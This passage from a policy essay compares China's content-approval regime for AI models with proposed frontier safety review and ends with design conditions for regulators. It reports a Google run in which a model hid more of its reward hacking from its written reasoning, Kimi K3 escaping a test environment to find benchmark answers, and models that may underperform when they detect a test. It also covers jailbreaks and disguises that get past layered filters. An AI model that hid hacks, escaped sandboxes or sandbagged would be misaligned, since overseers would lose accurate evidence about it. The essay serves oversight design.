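Training data and regulation also overlap as explanations. Chinese regulators require developers to screen their training data, and according to the account of the 2025 campaign, BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources. If a model lacks information about a protest because its developer removed the articles to satisfy a regulator, both data and regulation are responsible. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a similar point about comparisons between regions, where a developer's location affects its data, languages and moderation policies all at once.

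On balance, regulation best explains the filters and the refusals to write opinions about China. Regulation and concern for users' safety probably both contribute to the refusals to help people organise. Slanted answers may come more from the training data than from regulation. A developer could test regulation's effect on refusals by comparing the same model's refusal rates before and after tuning it for the security assessment, but no Chinese developer is known to have published such a comparison.

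### What happens when people use the models abroad

A company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers avoids the filters on the developer's website, but still gets any refusals and slant trained into the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites research which found that the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model appear in several languages and pass to other models trained on its answers. A model with a different name could therefore have some of DeepSeek's restrictions.

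*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, examined how Chinese models answer foreign customers. CEIAS put 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. For example, when CEIAS asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon began to praise the Chinese Communist Party's leadership.

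The topic of a question mattered more than the country. Questions about political opposition or human rights drew official Communist Party language even for countries that have little to do with China, while questions about food and geography usually got normal answers, except when they were about Taiwan. China's rules don't require models to use this language about countries such as Australia. Most likely, developers trained their models to be careful with certain subjects in China, and the models respond the same way when the question is about another country.

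On the ten most sensitive topics, China-centred content replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Mandarin. Only Alibaba's Qwen had a similar rate in both languages, at about 14%.

These numbers show what a customer might receive through OpenRouter, which may differ from what the downloaded models would produce because OpenRouter passes requests to different hosting companies that may add their own instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language and used Claude to score the answers.

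Ko found the opposite effect of language on questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko takes this as a sign that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners, but ten questions are far too few to support that conclusion. Even if the two versions disagreed on only four questions, all in the same direction, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator. To pass the test, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty or self-government, so an evasive answer could fail as well as one that repeated Beijing's position.

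Restrictions may also affect work that isn't political. CEIAS cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Severe flaws were up to 50% more likely when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject, for instance by saying the program was for use in Tibet. Nobody is known to have designed this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to treat such subjects as suspicious.

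A foreign company can retrain an open-weight model to remove known restrictions. The American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 and published the result. Unexpected restrictions are harder to remove because the company first has to find them. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because an inscription near the wall praises Mao Zedong. If the developer trained that refusal into the model, a foreign travel app built on it could fail in the same way, and the app's makers would be unlikely to guess why.

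## What can safety review learn from content approval?

China has shown that a government can get access to AI services before release, test them and make companies change them. It has done this more than a thousand times while its AI industry kept growing. This experience is useful for safety review, which here means checking before release whether a model could cause a disaster or help somebody cause one. The Chinese tests are less useful as a template, because they measure how often a chatbot gives obviously bad answers, whereas safety reviewers look for rare, severe harm that may not show up in an ordinary conversation.

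### Access, testing and growth

The administrative lesson has the best support. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed China's filing procedure, and Chinese developers have stayed close to their American competitors. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write code, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% in October 2026, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

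Nobody knows how fast China's AI industry would have grown without approval, and some local governments pay companies for a successful filing, so the industry's growth doesn't show that approval hinders companies little. More importantly, a filing delays only the public launch. Research is exempt, so a developer can train its next model while officials are still reviewing the current one.

A reviewer who stopped training would set a company back more than one who delayed a release. Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Filing in Beijing takes two months on average, and Chinese companies seem able to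 tolerate that.

Chinese officials also mostly ask for changes that developers know how to make, such as more fine-tuning or a longer keyword list. But if a safety reviewer finds that a model can help design a virus, the developer may have no quick way to remove that ability, since more refusal training would leave it in place.

### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a reviewer asks a model for help with a biological weapon in 1,000 different ways, and it refuses every time. If the tests are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 0.3%. For *n* clean tests, the limit is

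$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean tests | Failure rate they still allow | Failures in 10 million such requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

A failure rate of 0.3% would be excellent for political content, since China's general test tolerates bad output in one answer out of ten. The same rate could be disastrous for weapons, because someone who tries 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

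The limit also assumes that the reviewer's questions resemble those of real attackers. Attackers choose whatever wording gets through and share it, so they may succeed far more often than the test questions do. Researchers at Amazon got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release in June 2026.

Nobody can carefully check three million answers, so reviewers need other kinds of evidence. They can test each safeguard separately. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past the model's refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. If each safeguard stops all 300 dangerous requests in a test, that suggests it misses less than 1% of such requests. If the three fail independently, fewer than one dangerous request in a million will get past all of them. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may well get it past the filters too, so reviewers also have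 to look for requests that defeat all three.

They can also measure what the model can do with its safeguards off. If the model writes one working attack, that proves it can, however often it failed before. A few failures prove little, because a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail three attempts in a row 73% of the time, and 20 in a row only 12% of the time. A capability reviewer therefore needs many attempts and people skilled at getting a model to perform at its best. Asking each question once is good enough for measuring an average, but here it would make the model look weaker than it is.

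### Training to the test

When a Chinese developer trains its model to refuse to answer the regulator's questions, it is mostly doing what the regulator wants, because the regulator cares about the output itself. A safety reviewer often uses output as evidence of something else, such as whether the model cheats when nobody is checking, and training the model to produce the desired output can make that evidence unreliable.

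*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. Such shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, get the model a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

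Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

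Google found this in a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

If officials reject models whose reasoning mentions cheating, developers have a good reason to train models not to mention it, and the officials could lose a warning sign without knowing it. China's cap on refusals has a similar weakness, since a developer can satisfy it with evasive answers. Users can at least see when an answer about history is evasive, but they would probably never notice a hidden shortcut in a long program.

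A model might also do badly on purpose if it detects that it is being tested. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on this. The problem is less serious for content approval, because if a chatbot behaves well only during the test, its bad behaviour will soon become public after release. A hidden ability to design weapons, however, might not be discovered until someone used it.

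### Who writes the questions?

In China, the developer builds the question banks for its own assessment, and officials then test the model with their own questions. Safety review could divide the work the same way, because developers know best where their model is strong and outsiders can supply tests that the developer hasn't been able to train on.

Outsiders have to keep the answers away from the model as well as from the company. Constantin reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A score obtained this way is weak evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, but a safety reviewer would want to know that the model can get out of a test environment.

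China publishes its pass marks but not its officials' questions, whereas the American threshold is itself secret. China's approach suits safety review better, because developers can prepare for a known standard without memorizing the questions.

Some results will have to stay secret too, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. An independent review can partly make up for this. Anthropic (2025) removed some passages from its published pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, but included a review by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Readers could therefore see what an outsider thought of the argument, even though they couldn't check the missing passages.

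However, Anthropic chose that reviewer itself, and a company is unlikely to keep inviting a reviewer that fails its models. In China, unnamed agencies reportedly run some of the regulator's tests, so outsiders can't check whether those agencies have conflicts of interest.

### Reviewer capacity and repeat review

One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering limiting the thorough procedure to a smaller number of high-risk models. That spring, the CAC had already relaxed its security assessments for data exports, partly because it couldn't process all the applications. It now accepts more than 60 generative AI filings a month. Overworked examiners can delay companies or review filings less closely, and the public is more likely to hear about the delays than about the weaker reviews.

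Safety review would involve far fewer models than content approval does, but much more work on each. If twelve developers each released four covered models a year, and each review occupied six specialists for two months, the reviews would take 576 person-months a year. That would require 48 people working full time, not counting the staff needed to handle appeals or develop new tests. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's powers took effect.

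Updates add to reviewers' workload. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Yet on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A reviewer who had approved K3 and treated K3.1 Pro as a minor update would have missed this increase, and a rule that counted only the computing power of the original training run might have missed it too.

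China's rules are vague about when an update needs a new review. A safety regulator could instead require developers to run a short standard test on every substantial update, and repeat the full review only if the score rises sharply.

### Open weights and the cuts to Kimi

Moonshot planned from the start to let people download K3.1 Pro, and did so on 4 November. According to Maier, the company found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training data and to security tasks that the model practised for rewards. It removed both from the release version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

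Moonshot then compared two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. With three attempts per task, the version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The reduction was small for the effort involved, but it mattered because Moonshot was trying to avoid pushing the limits of freely available models. By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro from passing that model on this test.

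A rule based on this principle would be weak, though. If every developer may release anything slightly less dangerous than what is already public, the limit rises each time somebody exceeds it. Moonshot also justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the operator of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, while nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot's better argument is that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

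Researchers can test the model that Moonshot released but not the version without the cuts, so they can't confirm how much effect the cuts had. A reviewer with access before release could ask for both versions. If the review covered only public services, as China's filing does on a plain reading of the rules, it might never examine the downloadable model.

### Is China turning towards dangerous capabilities?

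*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the cuts to Kimi amid growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. The company also had reason to look responsible abroad, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. No regulator is known to have asked for the cuts, so they don't show that Chinese regulators now test for hacking.

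China's test for launching a generative AI service has, if anything, moved away from the risks of dangerous model abilities. TC260-003, the technical document of February 2024, told providers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these abilities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 dropped that paragraph, and none of the risks listed in the standard concerns these abilities.

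Chinese policy papers have moved the other way. SAC/TC260 and a national cybersecurity centre published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025, and version 3.0 has since followed. Version 2.0 warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, discusses loss of human control, and suggests grading a system's risk by its level of intelligence as well as by its use and scale. But it is guidance, and the written requirements for a filing don't include passing a test based on it.

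Chinese policy probably recognizes catastrophic risks but doesn't yet require any office to test for them, though officials may instead have meant to limit the launch test to things examiners know how to score. The state could start such testing fairly quickly, since provincial examiners already get unfiltered test accounts and SAC/TC260 could add hacking tasks to a revised standard. Finding examiners who can judge the results would probably take longer.

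### When a safety gate becomes a political one

A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power to stop one the government dislikes. India's permission rule, for example, followed a minister's complaint about a single answer.

Some people in the American government doubt that the danger is real. In September 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Under a licensing law, officials who share this view might decide whether to approve Anthropic's next model, and they might be too lenient with other companies' models. A later administration could have the opposite bias.

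Limiting the grounds for refusal helps keep politics out of safety review. An examiner who may test only for hacking and weapons has no reason to check what a model says about the president. Manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, is harder to separate from politics, because testing whether a model can sway voters means letting it argue about politics. The examiner could measure how many people change their minds and ignore which side they end up on.

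Companies also need a way to challenge a decision. Chinese developers probably lack one because the filing isn't officially a permit. A safety law that lets officials stop a release should state explicitly that it creates a licence, so that the ordinary protections apply.

### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a review that would go further than any system now in force. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlines five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

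1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". The government can block releases, internal use and training.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
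4. A much stronger model may not help to improve future models until a waiting period has passed.
5. The law also moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over internal models would close a gap in every release-based review. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a widespread belief among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that the strongest models inside the two companies are now too dangerous to release. A reviewer who sees only what companies want to release would never examine such models, even though someone could steal one or it could break out of a test.

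Content approval has given officials no experience with blocking training. Before training starts there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge the company's plans, its security and the results of its previous model. Those results can mislead. Kimi's hacking ability, for example, jumped between two versions without its developer planning it. Officials would have better evidence if they checked at several points during training instead of deciding once at the start.

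Embedded evaluators could see how a company trained its model, which is the surest way to find out whether the company trained it on the tests. But after a year in the company's office they might come to share its outlook, so a regulator would be wise to rotate them.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, about as long as a filing takes in Beijing. Lotz reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own frontier models. Two weeks may be enough for a first round of tests, but it is hardly enough to settle a dispute about the results.

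The category "other key national security risks" is weak because it resembles the catch-all entries in China's list of forbidden content. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would help, but officials can follow a well-defined process and still apply a vague standard.

Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan doesn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. He has a point about fixed costs, because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a review cost $5 million, for example, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $5 billion and half at one that brings in $10 million.

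One reply is that Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so a company that adapts a small model to read invoices would have nothing to submit. VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. But to address that danger, the law would have to cover small models, and Sacks's objection would then apply again.

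China requires only a lighter registration for apps built on a filed model, which suggests a partial answer to the complaint about capture. A safety law could examine the underlying model once and exempt ordinary adaptations, unless someone removes the safeguards or trains a dangerous ability past the threshold. This would spare small companies most of the cost of review, but it would also push them to build on a large company's model, as most newcomers in China now do.

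In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company has since gone public. A leading company can benefit from rules that keep every competitor in its current position. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and Anthropic would have to obey the same rules. Its commercial interest is a good reason to keep it from writing the tests or choosing the testers, but is not evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

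Other critics think Anthropic has asked for too little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That position makes regulatory capture less plausible, since a company that wanted protection from regulation would probably prefer one weak national rule. But it could raise costs for small developers, who might face several sets of rules.

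### Design conditions

The evidence supports eight conditions for a safety review, and each of them has a cost.

| Condition | Evidence | Cost or weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Test what the model can do with safeguards off, over many attempts | 1,000 clean refusals still allow a failure rate of 0.3% | Reviewers must protect a dangerous version from theft |
| Don't penalise written reasoning or train on reviewers' questions | At Google, the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Only someone inside the company can check this |
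| Publish the thresholds and keep the questions secret | Chinese developers can prepare for known pass marks; Kimi K3 looked up a benchmark's answers | Questions leak, so reviewers must keep writing new ones |
| Let the regulator choose the testers, and name them | Anthropic chose its own reviewer; nobody could identify China's reported testing agencies | Few organisations are qualified |
| Review again when measured ability jumps | Kimi's hacking score rose from 33.3% to 81% on the same base | Every substantial update needs a quick test |
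| Decide before anyone can download the model | Nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open developers lose more from a mistaken refusal, since they may have no other way to release |
| Cover only as many models as the staff can examine properly | The CAC struggled with its volume of filings | Some dangerous small models escape review |
| Refuse only on narrow written grounds, with reasons, a deadline and an appeal | India's permission rule followed a complaint about a political answer | Officials may have to decide before they are sure |

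The deadline for the regulator's decision is the hardest part to get right. If missing it means automatic approval, as it did in early American drug regulation, an understaffed office will let dangerous models through. If missing it means automatic refusal, officials can block a company they dislike by doing nothing. A law could instead send the case to a court or an independent panel when time runs out, and let the developer give the model to a few vetted partners while it waits. The regulator would then have to show why the public shouldn't get the model, and a model that can't be recalled after release would stay off the internet until the court or panel decided.
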